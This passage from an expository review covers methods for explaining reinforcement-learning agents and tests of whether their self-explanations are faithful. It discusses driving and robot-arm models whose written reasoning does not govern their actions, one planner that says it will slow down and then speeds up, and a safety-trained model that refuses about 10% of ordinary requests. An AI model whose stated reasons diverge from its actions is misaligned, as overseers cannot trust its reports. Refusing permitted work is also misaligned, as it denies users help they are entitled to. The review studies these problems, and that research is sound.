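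Kim and colleagues tested the coordinator on 90 questions. It chose the right tool 97.5% of the time with a few worked examples in the prompt and 96.6% without them. The smallest model they tried scored 88.7% and 85.0%, respectively. Most mistakes involved requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one tool could have handled. In a separate test of ten requests for new control policies, the debugger reduced the number of attempts and the number of failures. Without it, the coder tended to get stuck on the same error.

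These figures show that the system usually runs the right calculation, and most of its numbers come from the policy or a simulation. They don't show whether the explainer describes the results correctly. The researchers judged the explanations themselves, from a handful of examples, and ran no user study. The explainer is also instructed to relate the results to a description of the tank system. That makes the answers more useful to an engineer, but the explainer may give reasons that come from the description and not from the agent's policy. For example, a tool may find that pump 1 responds mainly to the error in tank 2. If the explainer attributes this to how the pipes connect, it is relying on the description, and the agent may have learned to respond this way for some other reason.

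### Turning the explanation back into rules

In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) leave much less to the language model. It translates the user's question into a database query, and other programs do the rest. The researchers also tried three language models for wording the answers, but the models left out some information and made mistakes in presenting it, so the researchers used a template instead.

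One agent tilts the antennas of mobile-phone masts. If a user asks "When will you uptilt?", the query retrieves every recorded step at which the agent tilted an antenna up. A program converts the measurements from those steps into levels such as "low", "medium" and "high". It then groups similar steps and, within each group, keeps the most common combinations of levels until they cover a set share of the steps.

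Suppose a group has 100 steps, its two most common combinations account for 50 and 25 of them, and the required share is 70%. The program keeps these two combinations and drops the rest. If signal strength and throughput are low in both but the tilt differs, the group's condition is "signal strength is low and throughput is low". The template joins the groups' conditions with "or".

This method addresses a weakness in Hayes and Shah's approach, which searches for a formula that fits every recorded state. In two of the four tasks that Terra and colleagues tried, the older method produced no explanation because the agent's actions were spread over every combination of predicate values, leaving no condition to report. The new method drops rare combinations, so it always produces an explanation but leaves out exceptions.

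The fixed wording lets a program convert the explanation back into rules and test them. A condition's weight for an action is the share of steps meeting the condition in which the agent took that action. If a condition held at 40 recorded steps and the agent tilted up at 30 of them, the weight for tilting up is 0.75. When several conditions apply, the program adds the weights for each action and picks the action with the highest total. If none applies, it uses the nearest condition.

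The researchers then measure how often the rules choose the agent's recorded action, and how much reward the rules earn when they replace the agent. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the best rules matched the agent 94% of the time and could complete the task in some episodes. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, simple two-level rules matched it 73% of the time but performed poorly, because a few wrong actions at critical moments are enough to drop the pole.

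The antenna results show that the two measures can point in opposite directions.

| What controlled the antennas | Agreement with the agent | Average reward per step (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | – | 0.554 |
| Rules with two levels | 70% | 0.544 |
| Rules with six levels | 80% | 0.505 |

The six-level rules match the agent's actions more often, but the two-level rules earn more reward. Reward is the relevant measure for an operator who wants to replace the agent with the rules, and agreement for one who wants to understand it. Even 80% agreement leaves one action in five unexplained.

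These tests can catch errors that a reader might miss, because a condition that sounds sensible but does not fit the agent lowers the agreement score. The tests cannot show why the agent acts on a condition, and the explanations are not meant to. The explanations are also long. The six-level antenna explanations had about 20 conditions, each combining several measurements, and the researchers did not test whether people could use them. A language model that shortened the text for readers could introduce errors after the tests were run.

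### Training a model to explain a policy

The language models described so far were general-purpose and learned about the agent only from the prompt. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) train a model further so that its explanations fit a particular policy. The model sees the situation but not the agent's action, so it has to write reasoning that would lead a reader to that action, rather than restate the action and justify it.

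Other language models act as the readers. They receive the situation and the explanation, then assign a probability to each possible action. An explanation earns more reward when they assign the true action a higher probability. Each sentence also earns reward equal to the change it makes in that probability, so a sentence that raises it from 30% to 50% earns 0.2. Reinforcement learning, which also produced many of the agents being explained, then trains the explaining model to earn more reward.

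Yang and colleagues don't use the readers' scores directly, because these are an imperfect stand-in for human judgments and people disagree about explanations. They train another network, a rectified flow model, to generate a range of plausible scores. During training, the program takes a set of random numbers z₀ and a set of scores z₁ from a reader, and mixes them:

z(t) = t × z₁ + (1 − t) × z₀, with t between 0 and 1

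The network takes the mixture, the situation and the explanation as input and learns to predict the direction from noise to scores, z₁ − z₀. After training, it can start from fresh random numbers and follow its predicted directions to a new set of scores. Different starting numbers give different scores, as different people would, and the program averages the scores for the true action to get the reward.

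The researchers tested the method on a *StarCraft* combat task and on two sets of multiple-choice questions answered by language models. It outperformed other ways of training the explaining model by 1.9% to 18.2%. Using the readers' scores directly, without the extra network, reduced performance by 6.9% to 12.4%. Human evaluators also rated the full method's explanations highest for accuracy, logic, usefulness for action and ease of reading.

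The mathematical argument for the extra network assumes that the readers' errors are random noise centred on zero. Under that assumption, the researchers prove a limit on how far the generated scores can differ from human ones. But in the search-and-rescue game, GPT-4's errors always favoured the engineer that clears rubble, and averaging does not remove a consistent bias.

Training counteracts the bias when it leads readers to predict the wrong action. If an agent explores first and leaves rubble alone, an explanation that makes readers expect it to clear the rubble gets a low reward, so the model has to learn the agent's actual habits. The reward doesn't correct the bias when a sensible reason and the true reason lead to the same action. An engineer that moves east might be heading for rubble or for an unexplored room, and an explanation that names the wrong one gets just as high a reward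 if it convinces readers that the engineer will go east.

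## Agents whose own words affect their actions

An agent can produce true sentences about itself that have no effect on its actions. For example, a designer might attach a small network to the agent's memory and train it to put the contents into words. If the agent doesn't use those sentences to choose its actions, deleting them would not change what it does, even if they were always accurate. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that the part of the driving model OmniDrive that plans the car's path does not receive the model's written reasoning as input. A separate language model that explains an agent from outside also has no influence on the agent's choices.

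To test whether an agent's words affect its actions, a researcher can edit the words and see whether the action changes to match. Suppose a robot writes "the charger is on the right" and moves right. If someone changes "right" to "left" and the robot then moves left, the sentence influenced the move. If the robot stops or spins round instead, the edit affected its action, but not through the sentence's meaning.

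### Causal Self-Talk

Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, trained agents to pass this test. They began with five requirements for a method of explanation: it should use terms that people understand (grounded), allow many forms of explanation (flexible), leave the agent's performance alone (minimally interfering), work for networks of any size (scalable) and describe the agent accurately (faithful). A network that puts the agent's memory into words, which they call a decoder, does well on the first four but isn't faithful. It shows that the memory contains some information, but not that the agent uses it.

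They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. A message has correlational faithfulness if the agent's behaviour fits it. It has causal faithfulness if the behaviour fits the new message when someone replaces the original with a different one.

The obvious fix is to feed each message back to the agent at the next step:

new memory = f(new observation, message, current memory)

This creates a path from the words to the action, but training has no reason to make use of it. The message only repeats what the current memory already contains, so the agent can do just as well by ignoring it. Causal Self-Talk therefore swaps the current memory for an older one from the same episode and keeps the message:

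new memory = f(new observation, message, older memory)

Now the message contains something that the memory lacks, namely whatever the agent has found out since. Roy and colleagues tried three ways of training the agent to use it:

- In the reinforcement-learning variant, the agent carries on acting after the swap and learns to earn as much reward as it can.
- In the memory-reconstruction variant, it learns to rebuild the memory that it would have had without the swap. The error is the squared difference between the two memories.
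- In the policy-distillation variant, it learns to give each action the same probability as it would have with its full memory.

The last two need only recordings of past behaviour, so the agent never has to act with the wrong memory.

The test environment was a simulated 3D building with a central room and four outer rooms. Each outer room held an identical duck with one of four made-up names, such as "dax" or "gavagai". The agent started in the central room with an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai", and could learn a duck's name only by entering its room and looking at it. Touching any duck sent the agent back to the central room with a new instruction, and touching the right one also earned a reward. The names had a 10% chance of being shuffled between trials, so a good agent had to remember where each name was and notice when that changed.

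The agent's messages gave its estimate of where the ducks were, either as four slots, one per name, or as a sentence such as "The gavagai is in the red room". To test causal faithfulness, the researchers inserted a message naming a random room and recorded whether the agent went there next. The ordinary decoder could not pass this test because its messages had no effect on the agent's actions. Feeding the messages back to the agent raised the score only slightly above chance. With the four-slot messages, all three variants of Causal Self-Talk raised the score substantially. With sentences, the reinforcement-learning variant did best and policy distillation had a moderate effect, while memory reconstruction either failed or disrupted the agent's learning.

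All the methods had similar correlational faithfulness with the four-slot messages, so someone who only watched the agents and read their messages could not have told which agents were using the messages.

Whenever the researchers inserted a message, they had to reset the agent's memory to its state at the start of the episode, so the message was the agent's only clue to where the duck was. The experiment therefore shows that the agent can act on its own sentence, but not how much the sentence contributes during normal operation, when the memory holds the same information. Roy and colleagues suggest swapping in more recent memories, which would leave the agent with other information to weigh against the message.

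They also point out that their task favours the reinforcement-learning variant, because an accurate message earns the most reward. In other tasks, a misleading message might earn more. The messages described only where the ducks were, and training required the ducks' true locations. A full answer to "Why did you do that?" would also need to include the agent's goals and plans.

### Robots that reason in text before acting

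Many recent robot policies write a few sentences of reasoning before they move. These policies are vision-language-action models, networks that take in camera images and text and produce movements. In most of them, the reasoning feeds into the part that produces the movement, but the duck experiment showed that the words may still have no effect. According to *VLADriveBench* (2026), evaluations of driving models had focused on how well the car drove, which left it unclear whether the reasoning influenced the action or merely accompanied it.

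Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied a driving planner that writes a description of the scene, then a justification, then a manoeuvre such as "keep lane", and finally produces a path. They distinguish two kinds of faithfulness:

- **Mechanistic faithfulness** requires each step to affect the path through the steps after it and in no other way. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, and the camera image must have no other route by which to restore the original path.
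- **Behavioural faithfulness** requires only that the recorded image, text and path are consistent with one another.

Taken literally, the mechanistic definition is too strict for a real car, which has to look at the road to know how sharply to turn. It is also hard to train for, because checking it requires intervening on the text repeatedly, so Foutter and colleagues trained for consistency instead. They prove that a mechanistically faithful planner would pass every consistency check if the checks are accurate. But a planner that passes every check may not be mechanistically faithful, since it could choose its path some other way and write text to match.

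The training uses a critic called Pinocchio, a model that estimates the probability that two items are consistent. It checks five pairs: image and description, description and justification, justification and manoeuvre, manoeuvre and path, and justification and path. The planner's reward is

reward = −(path error) + sum of log(probability of consistency) over the five pairs

plus a term for keeping to the required format. The path error is the average distance between the planned path and a human expert's. If Pinocchio gives all five pairs a probability of 0.9, the consistency term is −0.53. If one pair drops to 0.1, the term falls to −2.72, so a single contradiction is costly even when everything else fits.

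The planners trained on American driving data. These are the results for about 20,000 scenes from Germany:

| What training rewarded | Path error | All five pairs consistent | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond imitating examples | 6.12 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Reasoning that agrees with an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Reasoning that helps predict the answer | 5.55 | 25.0% | 38.0% |
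| Accurate paths and Pinocchio's scores | 4.32 | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent planner, though it was slightly less accurate and almost four in ten of its outputs still contained a contradiction. Rewarding predictive reasoning did worst, which is a reason for caution about methods that judge an explanation by whether it leads a reader to the right action.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, an outside model, both labelled Pinocchio's training data and graded the finished planners, so some of the improvement may come from learning what Gemini accepts. That is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because Gemini's labels agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair.

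Foutter and colleagues also painted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained planner recognised the hazard and responded because of it in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, a leading open driving model. That is about five scenes against three, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. The individual failures are more informative. In one, a planner wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then sped up.

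### Changing what the robot has written

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (*When Reasoning Helps Action*, 2026) applied the intervention test to two models and got opposite results. Alpamayo 1.5 was approaching a left turn with a yellow arrow, but wrote that it would accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the researchers replaced this with reasoning about the arrow, the model planned to slow towards a stop, and the error in its planned path fell from 8.83 metres to 2.02.

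They also built a program that nudges the model towards correct statements as it writes. On 300 difficult simulated drives, this reduced the share with a collision from 15.3% to 10.7%. Alpamayo's actions evidently depend on its text and improve when the text is more accurate.

The other model, DeepThinkVLA, controls a robot arm. The same program raised the accuracy of its statements about whether it was holding something from 69% to 90%, but its success rate stayed at about 78%. Without the program, the gripper moved as described after only 9.0% of statements about grasping or releasing. It moved the opposite way after 14.9%, and moved no more than two millimetres after the rest. Some of the cases with little movement may be harmless, because each piece of text covers only ten steps and the arm may still be on its way to the object, but this accounts less well for the opposite movements.

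Karnik and colleagues then replaced the arm's reasoning throughout 100 episodes:

| Reasoning the arm received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Corrected | 89% |
| Stated action reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Between 19% and 27% of the edited stretches produced a different gripper command, but gibberish changed the commands about as often as meaningful edits did. Counting changed commands alone would have made the reasoning look influential, even though its meaning apparently made no difference.

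An earlier test of the same model had a different result. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave DeepThinkVLA an instruction that named the wrong object. The model either reasoned from that instruction or received the reasoning it would have written for the correct one. Receiving the correct reasoning raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, with improvement on all ten tasks, but success was still 38 points lower than when the instruction was also correct.

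The most likely explanation is that the arm had other information to rely on in one test but not in the other. Trinh and colleagues used ten tasks in one scene with the same objects, so the camera image could not show which task to do. The instruction was wrong, and the right goal appeared only in the reasoning. In the replacement test by Karnik and colleagues, the arm still had a correct instruction. As with the ducks, words had the most influence when they gave the agent information it could not get elsewhere. An editing test in one situation is therefore a poor guide to how much the words matter in another.

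### Rewarding dependence on the reasoning

If an agent ignores its reasoning, a designer might reward it for doing otherwise. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried this with Qwen3-8B, a language model that had to decide at each point in a group conversation whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking was the right choice only about 13% of the time. The model wrote its reasoning first and then gave its decision, and earned

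reward = 1 if the decision is correct, otherwise 0, multiplied by (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

Dependence was 1 if cutting the reasoning short changed the decision, and 0 otherwise. So a correct decision earned 1.3 if it depended on the complete reasoning and 1 if it did not.

Cutting text short removes reasons, but it also disrupts the format in which the model makes its decisions. Without any reasoning, the untrained model spoke at nearly every opportunity, so any disruption pushed it towards speaking. To separate the two effects, Mendi and Bent compared half of the original reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. Before any training, keeping half changed 27.7% of decisions and using filler changed 40.3%. They attribute the difference of 12.6 percentage points to the content of the reasoning, and call this influence modest but reliable.

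The reward did not increase this gap. Three training runs with it ended with gaps of 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points, all below the untrained model's. Three runs that rewarded only correct decisions ended with gaps of 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points. The results varied too much between runs to show whether the two rewards had different effects, and a researcher who had trained each model once could easily have reported an effect that wasn't there. Mendi and Bent suggest that the model could earn the bonus by depending on the presence of reasoning, whatever it contained. A reward based on the comparison with filler would prevent this, but they did not test one.

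Their other evidence suggests that the reasoning didn't just justify a decision the model had already made. They trained simple classifiers to predict the model's decision from its internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.66 before the reasoning began, barely above the 0.63 they got from the conversation's text alone. The score stayed near that level until three quarters of the way through the reasoning and reached 0.98 at the end. A version trained to answer without reasoning made better decisions, but it gave users no reasoning to inspect.

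### Making descriptions and behaviour agree

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe their general behaviour, so the descriptions are closer to policy summaries than to reasons for single actions. The model writes its description in one conversation and acts in another, where it cannot see the description, so its words can affect its actions only through training.

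The method scores pairs. One part of each pair is a description, the other is a sample of behaviour, and the reward is high if the first would help someone predict the second. Training can raise this reward from either side:

loss = λ × (loss for behaviour) + (1 − λ) × (loss for descriptions)

With λ at 0, only the descriptions learn. With λ at 1, only the behaviour does.

The researchers first used imaginary coins. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, learned to produce sequences of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own bias. For half of the coins it never learned to state the bias. Self-CTRL then rewarded it for stating a probability p that fitted its own sequences:

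reward = (heads × log p + tails × log(1 − p)) ÷ total flips

If the model produces 70 heads in 100 flips, stating 0.7 scores −0.61, stating 0.5 scores −0.69 and stating 0.9 scores −0.76, so an honest report scores highest. On ten coins not used in this training, the fit between stated and actual bias rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than giving the average for every coin. A model that had learned the true biases of all the other coins reached 0.62. The improvement is strong evidence that the first model had learned to report on itself, because it never saw the right answers for the coins it practised on.

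The second test concerned rules for refusing requests. No formula can score a written rule, so Pres and colleagues used a jury of eight copies of the model, each prompted with a different ethical outlook, to judge whether a response complied with the rule. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read the trained model's rules and wrote new requests that the rules implied it should refuse. It also predicted responses to a set of borderline requests, with and without the rules. The gain from having the rules is

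gain = (accuracy with rules − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

| What training changed | Refused when its rule implied it should | Gain in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% | −0.09 |
| Descriptions | 92% | 0.81 |
| Both | 91% | 0.66 |
| Behaviour | 62% | −0.29 |

Without the rules, Gemini was right about 73% of the time for the model with trained descriptions, so a gain of 0.81 means the rules raised its accuracy to about 95%. A negative gain means the rules made its predictions worse. Training the behaviour left the rules vague and made the model more cautious in general, and Gemini could predict this caution without reading the rules. However, that version was the safest. It complied with 0.5% of the harmful requests in a standard test, down from 15%, although it also refused about 10% of ordinary requests.

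The reward measures only whether the agent's words and actions agree, so it cannot determine which should change. When the corridor robot says "I always move right" but sometimes goes left, training could change the sentence to "I usually move right" or stop the robot from going left. Either change makes the robot's statement true, but only the first would tell a user how the robot behaved before training.

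In one published example, a user asked the model to look through university applications for signs that minority candidates might struggle to fit in. The original model's rule prohibited discriminatory content, but the model offered to help. After behaviour training, it refused. After description training, it still offered to help, but its rule now prohibited things like instructions for suicide and recipes for illegal explosives. The jury gave both trained versions full marks. The narrowed rule is consistent with the response only because the two are unrelated, and the jurors had been instructed to reject irrelevant rules.

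Agreement is also uninformative when the rule is vague. In early attempts, the models often settled on the rule "be safe" for every kind of request, which is hard to contradict and useless for prediction. The researchers responded by asking for specific conditions and using jurors who would interpret a vague rule differently. The method worked less well on Qwen3-8B, which refused so few of the requests that a vague rule scored about as well as a precise one. A robot that always succeeds in training would pose the same problem, because its record would contain no failures to check against a statement about when it fails.

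### What a test can show about a spoken reason

Suppose a self-driving car tells its passenger, "I'm slowing down because there is a cyclist ahead." A consistency check would show that this explanation is false if the road was empty or the car sped up, but not if the car slows at every junction and mentions whatever happens to be nearby.

If the cyclist were removed from the scene, that car would still slow down, which would show that its stated reason was false. But this test only measures whether the cyclist affects the car's driving, not whether the sentence does. A car might react to cyclists directly and only then produce the sentence. Its stated reason would still be true and would probably satisfy most passengers. It would not satisfy an engineer who hoped to correct the car by editing its text, because the edits would not change how it drives.

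The right way for an engineer to test whether a car's words can guide its driving is to change a sentence and check whether the car responds according to the new meaning. Words that pass this test may still be false. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 generated text saying that it should move left because a stopped vehicle was blocking part of its lane, but there was no such vehicle. If the car moves left because of that text, the text correctly explains the decision even though it misdescribes the road.

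An edit that doesn't change the action is harder to interpret. The car may have had the same information from its cameras, or the edit may have come too late. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that changing a model's reasoning has less influence once the model strongly prefers an action, so an earlier edit to the same text might have worked.

The test behind Self-CTRL, whether an explanation predicts what the agent will do, is the most useful one for someone sharing the road with the car, and it requires no access to the car's workings. But as with the search-and-rescue agents, an explanation can give the wrong reason and still lead to the right prediction.

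## Robots that comment aloud on their own learning

Inner speech is the silent talk that people direct at themselves when they plan, decide or remember something. *A Social Robot with Inner Speech for Dietary Guidance* (Belcamino, Carfi and colleagues, 2025) summarises two accounts of it. According to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, children repeat a caregiver's instructions aloud and gradually learn to say them silently. Models of working memory describe a more everyday use, such as keeping a grocery list in mind while shopping. A person's inner speech can't explain anything to others because they can't hear it, but a robot can say its inner speech aloud.

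### A robot that listens to itself

Pipitone and Chella (2021), in *What robots want?*, gave inner speech to Pepper, a humanoid robot, and had it help a person lay a table. The robot knows the etiquette for an informal meal, for example that the napkin belongs on the plate. If the person says "Place the napkin on the fork", the robot proceeds as follows:

1. Speech recognition picks out the words "place", "napkin", "on" and "fork", and the robot looks up their meanings in its memory.
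2. It says, "I have to place the napkin on the fork."
3. A module that acts as an inner ear takes in this sentence. A rule matches it and produces the next one: "What does the etiquette require?"
4. The robot finds no fact in its memory that puts the napkin on the fork, and says that the position contravenes the etiquette.
5. This sentence triggers a rule for dilemmas, and the robot asks the person, "Sorry, do you desire that?"
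6. If the answer is yes, another rule raises the value of the action, and the robot carries it out.

The loop ends when no rule produces another sentence. The robot's words affect its actions by design, because each sentence can trigger the next rule. But the robot does not learn, by reinforcement or otherwise. It reasons over rules and facts that its designers wrote, and Pipitone and Chella list this among the limitations of their work.

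One participant did 30 trials with the robot talking to itself and 30 without. The robot completed 26 trials with self-talk and 18 without. In each set, 20 trials involved a conflict, such as a breach of etiquette, a request for an object already on the table or a faulty robot part. If the robot completed all 10 ordinary trials in each set, it resolved 16 of the 20 conflicts with self-talk and 8 without. Self-talk also increased the average time the robot took to start the requested action from 4 seconds to 59.

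The scoring favours the talking robot. A trial was supposed to count as a success only if the robot carried out the task without breaking the rules. In the napkin trial, the talking robot broke the etiquette rules after the person confirmed the request, and the trial counted as a success. For the robot without self-talk, the trial counted as a failure even if it put the napkin in the same place. Also, only the talking robot could ask the person what to do. A robot that asked "Are you sure?" without voicing its reasoning might have done as well, but the experiment did not include one.

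The participant also judged whether each trial was transparent, meaning that the robot's decisions could be traced, and said yes for 28 trials with self-talk and 12 without. Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues (2024) later used a better control group, who met a Pepper that spoke to them but not to itself. In *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism*, they report that inner speech changed how animate and intelligent the robot seemed. People can form these impressions without understanding the robot's decisions any better.

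### Self-talk in a surgical lesson

Pipitone, Cataldo and colleagues (2026), in *The robot and the nurse prepare for surgery*, applied the method in a setting where mistakes matter more. The robot Pepper taught people to lay out instruments for operations on blood vessels on a virtual table on a tablet. When a learner touched the suture scissors, Pepper looked up linked facts and said aloud, one after another, when surgeons use the scissors, where they go on the table, and what it means to cut a suture.

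The system is meant for operating-room nurses, but the pilot's only two participants were a vascular surgeon and a person with no medical background. Both rated their reassurance at 4 out of 5 with the self-talk and 2 without it. The layperson rated how well the robot reinforced the learning at 5 with self-talk and 2 without, while the surgeon, who already knew the material, gave 4 and 3.

Even for a pilot, the study provides little evidence about self-talk. Both learners had the self-talk session first, and they answered a questionnaire about whether they had trusted the robot more in the first session than in the second. In the self-talk session, the robot also volunteered facts about every instrument and told the learners whether they had put it in the right place. In the other session, it only answered questions and moved instruments on request. The learners may have just liked getting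 more information. The researchers gave a test at the end to make the learners aware of what they knew, and did not use it to measure their skills.

Belcamino and colleagues replaced the hand-written sentences with a language model. Their version of Pepper gives dietary advice, and its inner speech consists of short notes on what the user wants and whether the request is complete. Fourteen people read samples of these notes without seeing the original requests, then described what the user had asked for and what the robot would do. They scored an average of 2.81 out of 3. The lowest-scoring sample, at 2.00, came from a conversation in which the user changed the subject halfway through. Unlike the table-setting work, this study tested comprehension, although the notes largely restate the request. This robot does not learn by reinforcement either. It queries a database and uses a logic program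 to put meals together.

### Showing the TD error as emotion

A robot learning by trial and error has a temporal-difference (TD) error to communicate instead of rules of etiquette. This error is positive when a step turns out better than expected, and researchers first tried to show it through the robot's face and body.

Broekens and Chetouani (2021), in *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions*, set out a theory in which a robot expresses a positive TD error as joy and a negative one as distress. A robot that can simulate the future can also show hope when it foresees a positive error and fear when it foresees a negative one. They argue that people need these signals because they cannot tell a robot that is exploring, which should be left alone, from one that is following a bad policy, which needs correcting.

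In their example, a new household robot wanders around a bedroom. The owner thinks it is lost and leads it back to the living room. If the robot had looked happy in the bedroom and distressed when the owner pulled it away, the owner would have let it carry on. The example depends on the robot being curious, meaning that it earns reward for reducing its own uncertainty. A robot that earned reward only for fetching drinks would get no positive errors from exploring an empty bedroom, so it would show no joy there.

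In this theory, joy also fades with practice. Broekens and Chetouani plot the errors of an agent learning a ten-by-ten maze, and the errors shrink as its values settle. They see this as support for the theory, because people also get used to repeated pleasures. This is a problem for a teacher, though, because a robot that has mastered its task will look indifferent to it. Broekens and Chetouani leave open whether joy is the right expression when learning is going well. They add that people who see a robot show fear will probably expect it to respond to the danger.

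### How people misread the signals

Matarese and Sciutti tried such expressions on iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot that had to learn a sequence of coloured balls. Twenty-three people taught it by moving a joystick between −100 and +100. In one session the robot only pointed at the balls. In the other, its face reacted to the TD error, and its movements showed how certain it was. It looked at a ball and then pointed when it was certain, but first moved its hand about in mid-air, as if thinking, when it was uncertain.

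The glance worked well, and people began rating the robot's choice before it had pointed. The hovering hand caused a problem because people gave negative ratings while it was still in the air. These ratings were strongly negative when the robot went on to choose the wrong ball and slightly negative even when it chose the right one. The researchers suggest that people saw the robot needed help and wanted to tell it something. But the robot learns from ratings, so if it counts these early ones, it loses reward for showing doubt before a correct choice.

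Matarese, Sciutti and colleagues (2021) give a longer account of this work in *Toward Robots' Behavioral Transparency of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*. They conclude that movements revealed the robot's state better than facial expressions did, but that movements meant to show uncertainty sometimes led people to misinterpret the action.

*Transparent Interactive Reinforcement Learning using Emotional Behaviours*, by Angelopoulos, Rossi and colleagues, reports that people took the robot's facial expressions as reactions to the rating they had just given, although the expressions also reflected the robot's learning. The mistake is understandable because when a person's rating is the reward, it enters the TD error directly, so the face changes just after the person has moved the joystick.

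One robot, which had to guess a two-ball colour code, used separate emotions to respond to ratings and to indicate how certain it was. It showed joy or sadness after each rating, and hope or fear while pointing. It counted as certain if its Q-value for the action had changed by no more than 10%. As the TD error approached zero, the robot showed more hope.

Half of the 28 participants saw both sets of emotions, and half saw only the reactions to ratings. Of those who saw both, 78% thought the robot knew what to do next, compared with 64% of the others. That difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in how many people believed the robot had learned from them. With 14 people in each group, only a very large effect would have reached significance.

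### Putting the TD error into words

A spoken comment should be harder to misinterpret than a hovering hand. In *Unveiling the Learning Curve*, Angelopoulos and colleagues compared having a robot express its temporal-difference (TD) error in speech with having it show the error on its face.

The task is a simplified Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Two cubes start in random positions on three pillars, and the agent moves one cube at a time until they match an arrangement the participant has chosen. The rewards are the same as the corridor robot's, plus a penalty of −1 if the agent runs out of steps. Participants watched by video call, which showed each move on a screen beside a Furhat, a robot head that can display detailed facial expressions.

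After every move, the program looked up the TD error in a table. A value on a boundary belongs to the row nearer zero.

| TD error | What the robot says | What its face shows |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | "WOW, exploring is good for me." | Elation |
| 0.1 to 1 | "Excellent" or "I am doing great." | Strong surprise or happiness |
| 0.00001 to 0.1 | "Very good." or "I am learning." | Moderate surprise or happiness |
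| 0.000000001 to 0.00001 | "Good." or "I am getting better." | Slight surprise or happiness |
| 0 to 0.000000001 | "Not bad." or "I am learning in baby steps." | Confidence |
| −0.0009 to just below 0 | "Mhmm" or "I could have made a better choice." | Slight disgust or sadness |
| −0.001 to −0.0009 | "This is not good." or "That is not good at all." | Moderate disgust or sadness |
| −1 to −0.001 | "It was not a good move at all." or "This move was even worse." | Strong disgust or sadness |
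| Below −1 | "From all these mistakes, I should have learned something." | Anger |

The positive rows cover very unequal ranges because the researchers based the strength of the reaction on the logarithm of the error, citing evidence that people perceive emotional intensity this way. If the same error occurs twice in a row, the robot switches to the other phrase to avoid sounding monotonous.

Angelopoulos and colleagues call these comments inner speech, but unlike Pepper's sentences, which go back into its reasoning, the Furhat's comments only report a number that the learning algorithm has already used. The agent would learn in the same way if the robot were switched off.

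The researchers divided 108 people equally into three groups. One group heard the comments, another saw the facial expressions, and the third got a hybrid that used the face for small errors and speech for large ones. Participants were to press a stop button once they believed the robot had learned the best route from the starting arrangement to the chosen one. This measure is clever because people must commit to a judgment about whether the robot has finished learning, and the program can compare when they press the button with when the Q-table converges.

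### What the stop button showed

People who heard the comments pressed the button after fewer rounds of training than people who saw the faces (p = 0.046). Participants found the hybrid robot warmer than the one that only spoke (p = 0.027). Ratings of safety, comfort and reliability did not differ significantly. The researchers conclude that inner speech made the robot's learning more transparent, and that participants pressed the button as soon as the robot had learned the route.

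The evidence for this is weak. Stopping early is a good sign only if the robot has finished learning. The number of rounds also depends on how quickly the robot learned, which could vary because the starting position was random and each person chose a different goal. The gap between convergence and the button press is a better measure because it accounts for the robot's speed, and it did not differ significantly between the groups. The lack of a difference doesn't show that people stopped at the right moment, since all three groups could have been equally early or late. The published results do not give the average gap.

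The p-value of 0.046 for the stop button is also weaker evidence than it looks, because three groups allow three pairwise comparisons, and each could produce a false positive. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. This raises the p-values to 0.138 for the stop button and 0.081 for warmth, both above the usual limit of 0.05. The researchers also compared the groups on 18 adjectives, such as "awkward" and "emotional", and found three significant differences. If they compared all three pairs of groups on each adjective, they ran 54 tests, and chance alone would produce two or three significant differences on average.

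The study also had no condition in which the robot used neither speech nor its face, so the results can show whether speech works better than the face, but not whether either works better than nothing. Participants could see every move and the goal on the screen, and they might have judged the robot's progress just as well without either. Hilpert and colleagues found that observers do draw conclusions about learning from behaviour alone.

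A comparable experiment did include a robot that expressed no emotions. In *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning*, Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens (2023) asked 61 people to teach a small humanoid robot, NAO, to turn its eyes red, green or blue on command. One version of the robot replied neutrally, with phrases such as "Okay" and "Thank you". A second version used poses and words to express joy, distress, hope and fear based on the TD error. It said "Hooray" for joy, for example, and "This is a bit scary for me" for fear. A third version also named the cause of the emotion, as in "I am hoping for" followed by a colour.

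The emotions did not significantly affect how fast the robot learned or which colours people asked for. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only rating that differed was novelty, which was higher for the robot with emotions than for the neutral one.

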